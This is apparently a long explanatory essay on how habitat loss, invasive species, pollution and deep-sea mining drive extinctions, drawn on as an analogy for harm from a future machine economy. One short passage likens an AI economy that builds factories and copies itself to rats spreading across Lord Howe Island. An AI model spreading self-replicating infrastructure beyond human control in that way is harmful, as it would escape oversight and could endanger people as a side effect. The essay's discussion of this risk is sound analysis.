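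Between 2001 and 2023 the world's farmland shrank by 2 per cent while the value of what each hectare produced rose by more than 60 per cent, roughly as the ecomodernists had hoped. Cropland alone still grew by 5 per cent, however, expanding in Africa, South America and South-East Asia while shrinking in North America and eastern Europe. Land abandoned in one region does not help species that live only in another.

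Estimates of how much land is still intact vary widely because researchers measure different things. Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues (2025), in *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems*, scored every 300-metre square of land from 0 to 1 for how much of it people use and how intensively. In about 2022, 43 per cent of land scored below 0.01. GLAD, a mapping group at the University of Maryland, reports in *World's Intact Forest Landscapes, 2000-2025* that large unbroken stretches of forest cover only 8.4 per cent of ice-free land. Their area has fallen by 15 per cent since 2000, and the yearly loss has been increasing.

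The lowest figure comes from a 2021 study by the conservation biologist Andrew Plumptre and colleagues, who examined whether the animals were still there. The Oman Observer reported that only about 3 per cent of land still had its full range of native species, whereas earlier estimates from satellite images had put undamaged land at 20 to 40 per cent. Satellite images can show that a forest is standing but miss the loss of its animals to hunting.

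### The species–area rule

Larger areas have more species. In 1921 Olof Arrhenius proposed a formula for this that still fits a wide range of data, as *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) describes:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species, as in Wright's species–energy relation, and A is the area. The constants c and z depend on the place and the kind of animal or plant. For bats on islands, *Interactions between intrinsic and extrinsic factors shape island bat survival and extirpation* found a z of 0.3, so an island ten times as large has about twice as many bat species (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

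Conservationists often run the formula backwards to predict extinctions. If people convert a share x of a habitat, the share of species lost is

1 − (1 − x)^z

Many studies take z to be about 0.25, the value used earlier for the energy version of the rule. The slope of this curve is the number of species lost with each further hectare, which is (1 − x)^(z−1) times the number lost with the first.

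| Habitat converted | Species lost | Loss from the next hectare, compared with the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 44% | 5.6 times |
| 99% | 68% | 32 times |

Under this formula, species losses get much worse towards the end. Converting the first 1 per cent of habitat eliminates a quarter of 1 per cent of the original species, and converting the last 1 per cent eliminates 32 per cent of them, because by then every surviving species lives there.

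The result depends heavily on z, which isn't really constant. *Modelling the species-area relationship using extreme value theory* describes three phases, in which the number of species rises quickly over small areas, more slowly over medium-sized ones and quickly again over very large ones. In *Universal species–area and endemics–area relationships at continental scales*, Storch, Keil and Jetz (2012) measured a z for large areas of 0.29 for North American birds and 0.70 for Eurasian amphibians. With those values, losing half the habitat would eliminate 18 per cent of the bird species and 38 per cent of the amphibian species. A higher z also makes the curve straighter, and if z were 1, each hectare lost would eliminate the same number of species.

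How losses rise also depends on what one counts. The formula gives a snail that lives on one hill the same weight as an ant that lives everywhere. *Beyond species-area curves* used measures of diversity that give common species more weight, and found in a mathematical model that they rise in a straight line with area over large areas. By those measures, losing the last hectare is no worse than losing the first. The same is roughly true of individuals, since half a forest has about half the trees. Because people are a single species, the number of individuals is more relevant to human deaths than the number of species.

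### Does the rule overstate extinctions?

Predictions made this way are almost always much higher than the number of observed extinctions. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell offered an explanation in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011). If a bird lives throughout a square of forest 50 kilometres on a side, a surveyor finds it as soon as the survey reaches one corner, but loggers have to clear all 2,500 square kilometres to remove the last bird. The species–area curve describes how quickly surveyors find species, and He and Hubbell argued that eliminating a species takes a larger area than finding it, usually much larger.

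They tested this on maps of forest plots and American songbird ranges, and found that the usual method could overstate losses by more than 160 per cent. If it overstated the loss by 160 per cent when half a habitat disappeared, an estimate of 16 per cent of species lost would mean a true loss of 6 per cent. They added that habitat loss was still a real and growing threat.

Henrique Pereira and colleagues replied that the answer depends on where people clear the land. The species lost are the ones that live nowhere else, so

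species lost = species in the whole region − species in what remains

Nobody disputes that equation, but researchers rarely know the last number, so they use the number of species expected in a typical compact block the same size as the remaining habitat. If loggers clear the middle of a forest, the remaining ring stretches across more of the region than a compact block of the same area. It therefore usually contains more species, and the usual method overstates the loss. If loggers clear the edges and leave a block in the middle, the method can be about right.

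*He and Hubbell reply* (2012) rejected this objection but accepted a separate point from *Extinction and climate change* (2012), that species also die out for reasons other than habitat loss. Axelsen, Roll and colleagues (2013) re-examined the mathematics and defended the backward method in a comment with the same title as the original paper, *Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*. He and Hubbell answered in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships* (2013) that the method works only if we know how many species live in the remaining land or which ones live only in the destroyed land, and with that knowledge we could work out the losses without a curve.

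Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, showed that the backward method can understate losses if most ranges lie near the middle, so Pereira seems to have been right about the word "always". They took maps of where amphibians, birds and mammals live in nine regions on four continents and erased habitat in three patterns. The most species were lost when they erased habitat from the edges inwards, fewer when they erased it from the centre outwards, and the fewest when they erased scattered pieces at random. The pattern of clearing affected losses more than the average size of a species' range did.

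The continental data lead to a different conclusion about whether losses accelerate. Storch and colleagues counted how many species live only inside a square of a given size, and found that the number grows roughly as the area raised to some power. A power of 1 means steady losses, and a higher power means that they speed up. The power was 0.93 for amphibians in South America, between 1.2 and 1.5 for mammals, and 1.92 for birds in Eurasia. If these figures held all the way up to a whole continent, clearing half of it would eliminate about half of South America's amphibian species but only about a quarter of Eurasia's bird species.

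So as habitat is cleared, losses are fairly steady for animals with small ranges and accelerate for animals with large ones. Clearing half a continent would cause around three times the amphibian losses that the formula predicts with z at 0.25, so it is hard to treat the formula as an upper limit.

### Species that are alive but doomed

Before He and Hubbell, the usual explanation for the missing extinctions was extinction debt, the idea that past habitat loss has already doomed many surviving species but they are slow to die out. Suppose an island with 1,000 species loses 90 per cent of its forest. The formula predicts that 440 species will go extinct. If only 100 have done so, either the other 340 will eventually follow or they were never in danger.

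The difference matters for deciding what to do. If the 340 were never in danger, it would be enough to stop clearing the forest, but if they are doomed, somebody has to replant it. Watching the remaining forest for several decades without further clearing would settle the question, but this is rarely possible.

Hubbell told Scientific American that the usual method assumes that any loss of population, however small, dooms a species, "which is not reasonable". His complaint is fair, but his own method treats a species as safe until its last individual is gone, even though a single bird cannot breed. Joel Rybicki and Ilkka Hanski made this objection using simulations of species that live in scattered patches. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* argues that counting only immediate losses is still useful, because we need to know them before we can work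 out how many more the extinction debt will add.

### When a population collapses

A simple model, which ecologists have used in various forms since the 1960s, shows how a species can die out while much of its habitat is still standing. Imagine a butterfly that lives in scattered meadows. Each year it dies out in some meadows by bad luck and recolonises others. Let h be the share of the original meadows that still exist and p the share that have butterflies in them. Then

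rate of change of p = cp(h − p) − ep

where c measures how readily butterflies colonise empty meadows and e is the rate at which they die out in occupied ones. The population settles where gains equal losses, at

p = h − e/c

If e/c is 0.3, the butterfly occupies 70 per cent of the meadows in an untouched landscape. After farmers plough up half of the meadows, it occupies only 20 per cent of the original number, so its population has fallen by more than two-thirds. After they plough up 70 per cent, the butterfly dies out even though 30 per cent of the meadows remain, because too few butterflies reach the empty meadows to make up for local extinctions.

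Extinction can be very slow. If c is 0.1 a year, e is 0.03 and 29 per cent of the meadows remain, the butterfly will eventually die out, but once it is rare its numbers take about 700 years to halve. To anyone who visited in the meantime, it would seem to be surviving.

Every species has its own e/c, so no single percentage applies to all. In a 1994 review of studies of birds and mammals, the ecologist Henrik Andrén concluded that their numbers mostly follow the total amount of habitat until only 10 to 30 per cent remains. Below that, the small size and isolation of the patches reduce numbers further.

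The shape of the overall curve also depends on how much habitat loss a species can survive. Takashina and Kusumoto (2026), in *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, simulated about a thousand species with ranges of different sizes while developed land spread across a map. When species went extinct only after losing their whole range, each further unit of developed land caused more extinctions than the last. The same was broadly true when they went extinct after losing 90 or 95 per cent. When species went extinct as soon as development touched their range, the pattern reversed, and most extinctions came early. Reality is probably closer to the first case, since many species have survived losing part of their range.

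### Whether it matters how the land is divided

Takashina and Kusumoto also compared development that spreads from a single patch with development that starts in many small, scattered patches. For the same amount of land converted, scattered development eliminated fewer species at first because it seldom covered a species' whole range. Later, as the patches merged, losses rose more sharply than they did with a single patch. Scattered development also used up the land faster because it grew in many places at once.

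The simulation ignores what happens inside the leftover pieces, so it doesn't establish that spreading the damage out is better. Sun and wind dry out the edges of a forest. If they reach 100 metres in, a square forest 10 kilometres on a side has about 96 square kilometres of sheltered interior, while the same forest cut into 100 separate squares, each 1 kilometre on a side, has 64.

Ecologists disagree about how much breaking up a habitat matters. The "habitat amount hypothesis", which *Power Through or Keep Looking?* attributes to Lenore Fahrig, holds that the total amount of habitat mainly determines how many species live there. Nick Haddad and others have found that isolation and edges do further harm, especially as time passes. Both sides could be partly right if breaking up a habitat eliminates few species at first and more decades later. Surveys made soon after clearing would then tend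 to favour Fahrig's hypothesis.

### What survives on farmland

The basic formula treats converted land as if nothing could live on it, and that is plainly wrong. Foxes and crows live on farms, and so do many insects. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* covers a version that allows for this. It gives each kind of land a weight h between 0 and 1 for how well a group of species can use it:

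S = c(h₁A₁ + h₂A₂ + …)^z

Suppose farmers convert 90 per cent of a forest, and a hectare of farmland is a fifth as useful to the forest's birds as a hectare of forest. The birds then have the equivalent of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 28 per cent of their old habitat, and 27 per cent of their species disappear, compared with 44 per cent if farmland were useless to them. Once 99 per cent of the forest is converted, converting the next hectare eliminates about three times as many species as converting the first, compared with 32 times as many if farmland were useless. Most of the steep rise in losses near full conversion therefore comes from assuming that nothing can live on converted land. That assumption would be good for a car park and might be good for land covered in machinery.

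Tim Newbold of University College London and many colleagues have compared what lives at sites that people use in different ways with what lives at similar sites in natural vegetation. *The database of the PREDICTS project* describes their data, more than 3.2 million records of over 47,000 species at about 26,000 places. In a 2015 analysis in *Nature*, they found that sites in the worst-affected habitats had on average 77 per cent fewer species and 40 per cent fewer individuals than undisturbed ones. Averaged over all the world's land, sites had about 14 per cent fewer species and 11 per cent fewer individuals.

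These are probably underestimates. If only 3 per cent of land still has all its species, many of the natural sites used for comparison had already lost some.

How intensively people use land seems to matter at least as much as what they use it for. In *Global effects of land-use intensity on local pollinator biodiversity*, which used the same kind of comparison, most land used lightly or moderately had more pollinator species than untouched vegetation, though cropland was one of the exceptions.

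Local species counts can also miss large regional losses. Imagine ten hills, each with ten kinds of snail that live nowhere else. If quarrying wipes them out and the same ten common species move onto every hill, each hill still has ten species, but the region has gone from a hundred to ten. Local counts can exaggerate regional losses too, because a bird might disappear from half the farms in a country without being close to extinction. *Should Regional Species Loss Be Faster or Slower Than Local Loss?* warns that losses measured at one scale may be much larger or smaller at another.

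### Which species go first

The snail example is an extreme case of a worldwide pattern. *Widespread winners and narrow-ranged losers* (Newbold, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) shows that species that live in many places tend to do well on land that people use, while species with small ranges tend to disappear from it. One project can cover the whole of a small range, and a species that has never spread far may be unable to cope with conditions unlike those at home. People have about as wide a range as any animal, so they face very little of this risk.

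Large animals are more vulnerable than small ones, partly because of the heavy demands Murphy mentioned. Most also breed slowly, so they take a long time to recover from a bad year. If only a few thousand people were left, they would take centuries to become numerous again.

An animal that eats only one kind of plant dies out when the plant does. People can eat a wide variety of foods, and small groups have lived mainly on seals, on reindeer, or on coconuts and fish. But eight billion people cannot live on those foods. They get more than half of their plant calories from wheat, rice and maize.

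People look like one of Newbold's winners, then, if we ask only whether some humans would survive. But most people now alive look much more like specialists, because they live almost everywhere but get most of their food from the 12 per cent of ice-free land that grows crops. A competitor could starve most of them by taking only that land.

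## What drove species extinct, and why recorded extinctions slowed

Recorded extinctions rose for about four centuries, peaked in the early 1900s and have fallen since, while people went on using more land and far more energy. This does not fit the species–area rule, which predicts that losses speed up as people convert more habitat.

Saban and Wiens (2025), in *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, analysed 912 plant and animal extinctions since 1500, using data for nearly two million species. Butler (2025) explains in *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us* that they dated each extinction mainly by the last sighting of the species. The recent decline in recorded extinctions appears in plants, land vertebrates and arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs.

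### Islands and rivers

Nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and Hawaii alone accounted for almost a quarter of those, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025). Three-quarters of the continental losses were in rivers and lakes. That leaves only about 80 species known to have died out on continental land in five centuries, even though most farms and cities are there. Past extinctions are therefore weak evidence, for either side of the argument, about what happens when people plough up a continent.

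*Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* compares land vertebrates that live only on islands with all other land vertebrates. Since 1500, about 3.1 per cent of the island species have died out, compared with 0.3 per cent of the rest. Invasive species introduced by people were the most frequent cause of extinction on islands. Rats, pigs and goats ate or outcompeted animals and plants that had evolved without them. Fernández-Palacios et al. (2021) note that traits suited to island life, such as laying fewer eggs, also make island species more vulnerable to people and what they bring.

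Fresh water covers only about 1 per cent of the Earth's surface, but people dam it, drain it and empty their waste into it. Many freshwater animals have nowhere else to go. *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) mentions snails that live in a single spring and fish that live in a single Chinese lake. This fits the view that the human footprint's overlap with animals' habitat matters more than its total size, since people and freshwater animals need the same small part of the planet.

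### Extinctions against energy use

The same two biologists, Wiens and Saban (2025), traced the extinction of genera, which are groups of closely related species, by decade. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* found that 102 genera have died out since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of those that conservationists have assessed. The worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

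World energy use, counting firewood, has risen from under 2 terawatts in 1900 to about 20 now. Recent decades had fewer extinctions than the decade starting in 1900, but they would have had at least ten times as many if extinctions were proportional to energy use.

That test is a little unfair, because clearing a field can eliminate a beetle species only once. Extinctions per decade should depend on how much new land people take, not on the total they hold. But the proportional rule still fails when judged by new land. By Krausmann's figures, cropland grew by about 6 million square kilometres between 1910 and 2005, nearly as much as in all the thousands of years before.

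Much older losses also fit the rule badly. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. The other 271 disappeared when people were few and had little power beyond fire and muscle. A changing climate contributed, though Cowie and colleagues report that most researchers think humans played the larger role in the loss of the biggest animals. In Hawaii, about half the bird species died out in the 500 years before Europeans arrived in 1778, because settlers with stone tools cleared habitat and, along with the animals they brought, preyed on the birds.

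Humanity's growth still made things worse overall. Since 1500, mammal species have disappeared at about 70 times their earlier average rate. But the losses came in bursts, often when people first reached a place, which the proportional rule cannot explain.

### Did the most fragile species go first?

Wiens and Saban suggest that many of the most vulnerable genera have already gone extinct, leaving others that can withstand the same threats. The Pacific island of Rurutu once had 19 land snail species, all from one family, that lived nowhere else. Biologists who searched its last patches of native vegetation found only empty shells, so even if people treat the island badly, it has none of those species left to lose.

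This could make extinctions peak early even if nobody behaved better. Suppose a hundred islands each have ten bird species that live nowhere else and cannot survive rats. Once ships have brought rats to every island, all thousand species are gone, and shipping can then grow a hundredfold without eliminating another. The extinction rate depends on how quickly ships reach new islands, and hardly at all on how many ships there are.

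But a new kind of threat puts a new set of species at risk. A bird that can live with rats, for example, may still need the forest. Among the land vertebrates that live only on islands, 34 per cent now face a high risk of extinction, so the survivors are not especially secure.

This may be why Saban and Wiens found that past losses were a poor guide to which groups are most at risk today. *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* reviews the few studies that compare extinction rates in fossils with present risk, and most found that the two are positively correlated. But the fossil studies cover millions of years, while Saban and Wiens cover five centuries in which the main threats changed.

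### Losses that come late

Slow record-keeping could explain part of the decline. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, the standard catalogue of species at risk, and lists a species as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt. Cowie and colleagues give the example of the Eskimo curlew, an American wading bird last reliably sighted in 1963. The IUCN still treated it as possibly alive when they wrote. The IUCN has good reason to be cautious, because conservationists might stop protecting a species that was wrongly declared extinct.

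Wiens and Saban checked whether such cases would change their result by adding 37 genera that the IUCN considers possibly extinct. With these included, some decades since the 1960s look worse, but the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s are still the worst. A delay of a few decades also cannot explain a decline that began more than a century ago.

Extinction debt is harder to rule out. Rats can wipe out an island bird species within a few years, while a forest species may take centuries to die out, so the slowdown could be a lull between fast extinctions on islands and slow ones on continents. But the recorded extinction dates would look the same if most continental species were safe.

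### Animals that nobody counts

The Red List covers every known bird species but fewer than 2 per cent of known invertebrate species. Invertebrates, or animals without backbones, make up at least 95 per cent of known animal species. Some losses leave almost no trace. According to CREAF (2026), a Spanish ecological research centre, an oak and a hornbeam vanished from Tenerife before any botanist studied them, and scientists know of them only from fossil pollen.

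Cowie and colleagues tried to estimate the missing extinctions from land snails, which leave shells behind. Experts had assessed a random sample of 200 species, and Cowie's team concluded from this that 10 to 17 per cent of all land snail species may have died out. They then assumed that the same was true of every species outside the sea, that three-quarters of species live outside the sea, and that marine losses were negligible:

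0.75 × 10% = 7.5%

0.75 × 17% ≈ 13%

Out of about two million known species, that means 150,000 to 260,000 extinctions since 1500. The Red List had 882 at the time.

They call the first of these assumptions bold, and it is probably too bold. Land snails barely move, and many live on only one island or hill. Butterflies and dragonflies, which can fly away, seem to have fared better. Plants offer another check, because botanists have searched for them for centuries. Island Conservation (2019) reported that 571 seed-bearing plants had died out in 250 years, nearly four times as many as earlier estimates. The true number must be higher, but 571 is less than 0.2 per cent of known seed-bearing plant species. If plants had died out at the rate Cowie's team estimated for snails, the total would be in the tens of thousands.

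Much of the argument is about which total to use when calculating the share of species that have gone extinct. In one family of diving beetles with about 4,000 species, the IUCN had assessed 24 and listed six as extinct, though one of those six is alive in New Caledonia. Dividing six by 4,000 gives 0.15 per cent, which assumes that no extinctions were missed among the unassessed species, while dividing by 24 gives 25 per cent, which assumes that the assessed species were chosen at random.

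Wiens and Saban think the assessors did not choose species at random. They found 32 insect genera that had living species but whose only assessed species was extinct. They calculate that even if the Red List were a fair sample of insects, only about 139 more insect genera would have gone extinct. They add that genus extinctions are just as rare in groups the IUCN has covered well, such as amphibians and most fish. But counting genera misses many species extinctions, because a genus is extinct only when all its species are, and the average amphibian genus has more than 14.

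Unrecorded extinctions make the total larger, but they would hide an acceleration only if most of them were recent. They might be, since perhaps 80 per cent of insect species have no scientific name yet, and many of those live in tropical forests that people have cleared since 1950. Unrecorded extinctions are a much weaker explanation for the decline in recorded bird and mammal extinctions, because people have watched those animals closely.

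Protection has also helped birds and mammals, and Wiens and Saban attribute part of the slowdown to it, but it came too late to explain why the slowdown began. The loss of plant, arthropod and mollusc genera peaked in the late 1800s, when almost nobody was trying to save them. The spread of ships and their rats to the last untouched islands seems to be the best explanation for this early peak. It remains uncertain whether extinctions have slowed at all among insects or in continental forests.

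### Is a mass extinction under way?

The ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued in 2023 that the loss of genera among land vertebrates was rapidly accelerating, and that this mass extinction could bring down civilisation. Wiens and Saban object that Ceballos and Ehrlich plotted a running total, century by century, which keeps climbing even if fewer genera are lost each decade than in the one before.

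A mass extinction is commonly defined as the loss of at least 75 per cent of species in a geologically short time. Less than 2 per cent of bird and mammal genera have gone extinct since 1500. Cowie and colleagues accept that losses are nowhere near 75 per cent, but think a mass extinction has probably begun. At the 300 to 520 extinctions a year they estimate, three-quarters of known species would be gone roughly 3,000 to 5,000 years after 1500. It would take over 800,000 years at the recorded rate of 912 extinctions in five centuries. Neither rate is likely to stay constant, but the gap between them shows how much the projection depends on those 200 snails.

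The exchange became heated. Wiens and Saban titled one reply to their critics *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025). Cowie wrote, in a letter quoted by The Spectator (2025), that playing down a mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen". How people might use the figures has no bearing on whether they are correct. And Wiens does not think the danger is small. He told Science News, for its article *A sixth mass extinction?*, that climate change could still eliminate 30 or 40 per cent of species in the next hundred years.

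In the same article, Ceballos calls the disagreement semantic, and Ehrlich says that counting extinct species hardly matters if only a small population of each insect is left. Ehrlich's point is more directly relevant to whether indifference is harmless to people, because people are a single species.

### What threatens species now

Habitat loss has replaced invasive species as the main threat. Mongabay reports that extinctions from habitat loss have increased over time, while those from overharvesting and invasive species have declined. So the total fell even though extinctions from habitat loss, the cause most closely tied to people's use of land, were rising. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, quotes Wiens as saying that rapidly changing causes make it "problematic to extrapolate" from past extinctions.

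Extinction risk has also shifted towards the continents. Land vertebrates found only on islands were ten times as likely as others to die out after 1500, but they are now less than twice as likely to be at high risk (34 per cent against 19 per cent). Because there are far fewer of these island species, they account for about 2,600 of the land vertebrates now at high risk, while other species account for about 4,600.

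Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) ranked the present causes of biodiversity loss in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, a review for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature. They screened more than 45,000 studies and kept 163 that compared at least two causes. They counted how often each cause outranked another, so that a cause would not rank highly just because many people had studied it. Changes in land and sea use came first, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting, fishing and logging, and then by pollution. Climate change and invasive species came last.

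The order is only a rough guide. The top two causes were too close to rank with confidence, and nearly 30 per cent of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking. In fresh water, pollution came second. Climate change came last as a cause of falling populations but first as a cause of changes in which species live together.

Invasive species rank low despite causing so many extinctions because the review covered many kinds of recent change, mostly since the 1970s, and few of those changes ended in extinction. Farming can shrink the populations of thousands of widespread species without wiping out any of them, while rats on a few small islands can wipe out dozens of species and barely affect the world's total number of birds.

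Later work gives pollution a larger role. Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025), in *The global human impact on biodiversity*, combined 2,133 publications that compared places affected by people with similar places that were not, nearly 98,000 sites in all. For the number of species they had 1,139 comparisons. They report the result as the logarithm of the ratio between affected and unaffected sites, which averaged −0.181. Turned back into a ratio, that is

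e^(−0.181) ≈ 0.83

or about 17 per cent fewer species, with a likely range of 7 to 25 per cent. In *The devastating impact of humans on biodiversity*, a statement from the institute where several of the team work, Koechlin (2025) rounds this to "almost twenty percent". Pollution and habitat change did the most damage, and the larger animals lost the most species.

Keck and colleagues warn that some experiments may have used unusually strong doses of pollution or habitat change, which would push those two up the ranking. They also found no general tendency for affected places to become more alike, as when the same few common species move in everywhere, although they had expected one. Places far apart tended to become more alike, but nearby ones became more different.

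These results match the footprint much more closely than the extinction dates do. Places that people use or pollute usually have fewer species, whether or not any species has died out worldwide. But most of the studies compare sites at one time, so they cannot show whether each new hectare used does more damage than the last.

### A small footprint that spreads

In June 1918 the steamship *Makambo* ran aground on Lord Howe Island, which lies between Australia and New Zealand and covers about 15 square kilometres. Black rats got ashore, and over the following years five kinds of bird that lived nowhere else disappeared. The ship's owners had no interest in the birds and gained nothing from their deaths, so the extinctions were purely a side-effect harm.

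Unlike a quarry, which grows only when people enlarge it, rats enlarge their own footprint by breeding. If ten rats come ashore and their numbers double every three months, there will be 100,000 of them in a little over three years. A rat uses about 2 watts, so together they use about 200 kilowatts, much less than the average output of one large wind turbine. Their footprint is negligible in energy terms, but they reach every nest on the island, which is the birds' whole range.

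Rats also keep preying on a species after it becomes scarce. A logging company leaves the last few trees if cutting them no longer pays, but rats that run short of eggs live on seeds and insects, stay numerous, and eat the next egg they find.

Old farmland is nearly the reverse. Fields that people have ploughed for a thousand years take a lot of plant growth from other species every year, but the species that could not live with ploughing left or died out long ago. Such a footprint can be enormous and cause few new extinctions, as long as it stays on the same land and nothing harmful leaks out of it.

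An AI economy could resemble either. A company that packed more computers into its existing buildings would be more like the old farmland, at least if its power also came from existing sites. Critch's factories that build more factories would spread more like rats, without anyone deciding to build each one. People live on every continent, but pollution can reach all of them, and so could machines that copied themselves.

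Something that spreads by itself is also hard to remove. A company can close a quarry in a day, but the managers of Lord Howe did not try to clear the whole island of rats until 2019, a century after the wreck.

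## Whether distance protects: evidence from the deep sea

Distance protected the birds of Lord Howe Island from rats until a ship ran aground there. Bardi and others hope that distance will protect people more reliably from machines that have moved to deserts or into space. The deep sea offers a test of that hope, because people have never lived there and until the last century wanted almost nothing from it.

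The deep sea is usually taken to start at 200 metres, where there is too little sunlight for plants to grow, and its floor covers about two-thirds of the planet. Most of its animals live on dead plankton, droppings and other scraps that sink from above. Only about 1 per cent of what grows at the surface reaches the abyssal plains, the flat, muddy sea floor 3,000 to 6,000 metres down. So these animals live far from people but depend on the surface. People living thousands of kilometres from a machine economy in the Sahara would be in a similar position, because they would share the same atmosphere.

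People do some harm to the deep sea without taking any interest in it, because what they release at the surface sinks or mixes downwards. Other harm begins only when people find something there worth taking.

### What sinks from the surface

In 2017 the marine biologist Alan Jamieson and colleagues reported on amphipods, shrimp-like scavengers, that they had trapped at depths of about 7,000 to more than 10,000 metres in the Pacific's Mariana and Kermadec trenches. Every sample contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chemicals that manufacturers used mainly in electrical equipment until governments began banning them in the 1970s. Animals from the Mariana Trench had about 150 to 900 nanograms per gram of dry tissue, and those from the Kermadec Trench had 18 to 43. The most contaminated animals had roughly 50 times as much as crabs from rice fields beside one of China's most polluted rivers.

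PCBs barely dissolve in water and cling to living matter. They are about a million times more concentrated in plankton than in the water around it, according to *Organic matter degradation causes enrichment of organic pollutants in hadal sediments*. When the plankton dies and sinks, the PCBs sink with it. Microbes then break down the dead plankton much faster than the PCBs, so the concentration of PCBs in what remains rises. A particle that sinks 100 metres a day reaches the bottom of a 10,000-metre trench in 100 days, so depth delays this kind of harm very little.

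Other work suggests the trenches are not unusual. *Occurrence of polybrominated diphenyl ethers and benzotriazole UV stabilizers* mentions several studies that found higher levels of such pollutants in the deep sea than in shallow water. Plastic also reaches the deep sea. For *Microplastics and synthetic particles ingested by deep-sea amphipods*, Jamieson's team examined 90 amphipods from six Pacific trenches and found plastic or other synthetic particles in 65.

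Finding a chemical in an animal does not show that it harmed the animal. A 2011 review, *Man and the Last Great Wilderness*, described the effects of chemicals on deep-sea life as mostly unstudied. One of the few signs of an effect came from rattail fish from below 1,000 metres, which had switched on an enzyme that helps process such chemicals. Killer whales are a worrying precedent, because PCBs threaten more than half of their populations almost five decades after emissions peaked. But nobody knows whether the chemicals harm amphipods in the same way.

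Heat takes much longer to arrive. Much of the water at the bottom of the Pacific was last at the surface many centuries ago. The abyss has warmed by at most a few hundredths of a degree per decade, fastest near Antarctica, where cold surface water sinks. Sunke Schmidtko and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the ocean as a whole had lost about 2 per cent of its oxygen since 1960. Warm water holds less oxygen, and a warm surface layer mixes less with the water below.

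Warming could also reduce the food supply, because less plankton grows where surface waters mix less. Daniel Jones of Britain's National Oceanography Centre and colleagues estimated in 2014 that, with high emissions, the total mass of animals on the sea floor would fall by about 5 per cent by the end of this century. That loss is modest, but the slow spread of heat that has protected the abyss so far would also make the damage hard to stop. Even if people stopped warming the surface tomorrow, heat already in the ocean would keep moving downwards for centuries.

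### When the catch is worth the trip

Deep-water fish were safe from trawlers until boats had the engines, winches and sonar to reach them, and until shallower stocks had declined enough to make the trip worthwhile. Jennifer Devine and colleagues reported in 2006 that the numbers of five such species in scientific surveys off Atlantic Canada fell by 87 to 98 per cent between 1978 and 1994. The trawlers wanted only some of these species and caught the others by accident. Many deep-water fish live for decades and breed late, so a few years of fishing can remove a stock that took a century to grow.

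Trawl nets also break the corals on underwater mountains. Off Tasmania, Franziska Althaus and colleagues found about a hundredth as much coral on trawled mountains as on untrawled ones, and about a third as many other large bottom-dwelling animals. Five to ten years after trawling had largely stopped, they saw no clear sign of recovery. The boats came for the fish, as a hunter comes for deer, and destroyed the corals as a side effect.

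Depth still gave a lot of protection. Few trawlers fish below 2,000 metres, so nets have never touched most of the deep-sea floor. People could not profitably catch the animals of the abyssal plains, but many of these animals live on or among nodules that contain valuable metals.

### A mining track after 44 years

These lumps, called polymetallic nodules, are about the size of potatoes and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. More than 21 billion tonnes of them lie in the Clarion–Clipperton Zone, an area of about 6 million square kilometres between Hawaii and Mexico. They grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so new ones form too slowly to help animals that need a hard surface to live on.

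In March 1979 the Ocean Minerals Company drove a 14-metre-long mining machine across the sea floor there for four days, at a depth of about 4,700 metres. It disturbed about 0.4 square kilometres. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (Jones, Arias and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of the track by remotely operated vehicle. The survey compared the track with the sea floor beside it, with an undisturbed site about 2 kilometres away, and with photographs from 1978.

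The track looked much as it had in 1979, apart from a few plastic bags and other litter that had collected in it. The machine had moved on two giant screws, which left furrows 20 to 80 centimetres deep. Mud settles in this region at no more than about 11 millimetres per thousand years, so even the shallowest furrow would take at least 18,000 years to fill.

Life had returned unevenly. Where the machine had collected nodules, there were fewer than 0.1 large animals per square metre, compared with 0.33 at the undisturbed site, and almost none were fixed in place. The team saw two large sponges, but both were growing on nodules the machine had missed. Small animals in the mud were nearly as numerous as elsewhere, and xenophyophores, single-celled organisms that can grow to several centimetres across, had settled even in the worst-hit parts.

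The sediment cloud the machine stirred up seems to have done little lasting damage. Large animals were more common beside the track, where up to a centimetre of sediment may have settled, based on a model, than at the undisturbed site. This counts against the fear that a mine would smother everything around it, although a four-day test stirs up far less sediment than a mine running for 20 years.

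A commercial mine might cover 400 square kilometres a year, a thousand times the area of the whole test. A mined area would also recover less well than the old track, because the machine left many nodules behind and because small deep-sea animals probably recolonise bare mud mostly by crawling in from the sides. The nearest undisturbed mud is 5 metres from the middle of a 10-metre-wide track, but 10 kilometres from the middle of a square mine covering 400 square kilometres.

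### The test of a modern machine

In October 2022 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, tested a modern collector in the same zone. The machine drove more than 80 kilometres across the sea floor and brought up over 3,000 tonnes of nodules. *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity* (Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues, 2025) compared animals from the mud before and after the test, both where the machine had been and at untouched sites. The untouched sites helped distinguish natural changes from the effects of mining.

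| Where they sampled | Animals per square metre, September 2022 | December 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the machine's tracks | 168 | 106 |
| 400 metres from a track, under its sediment cloud | 168 | 178 |
| Nearer untouched site | 215 | 234 |
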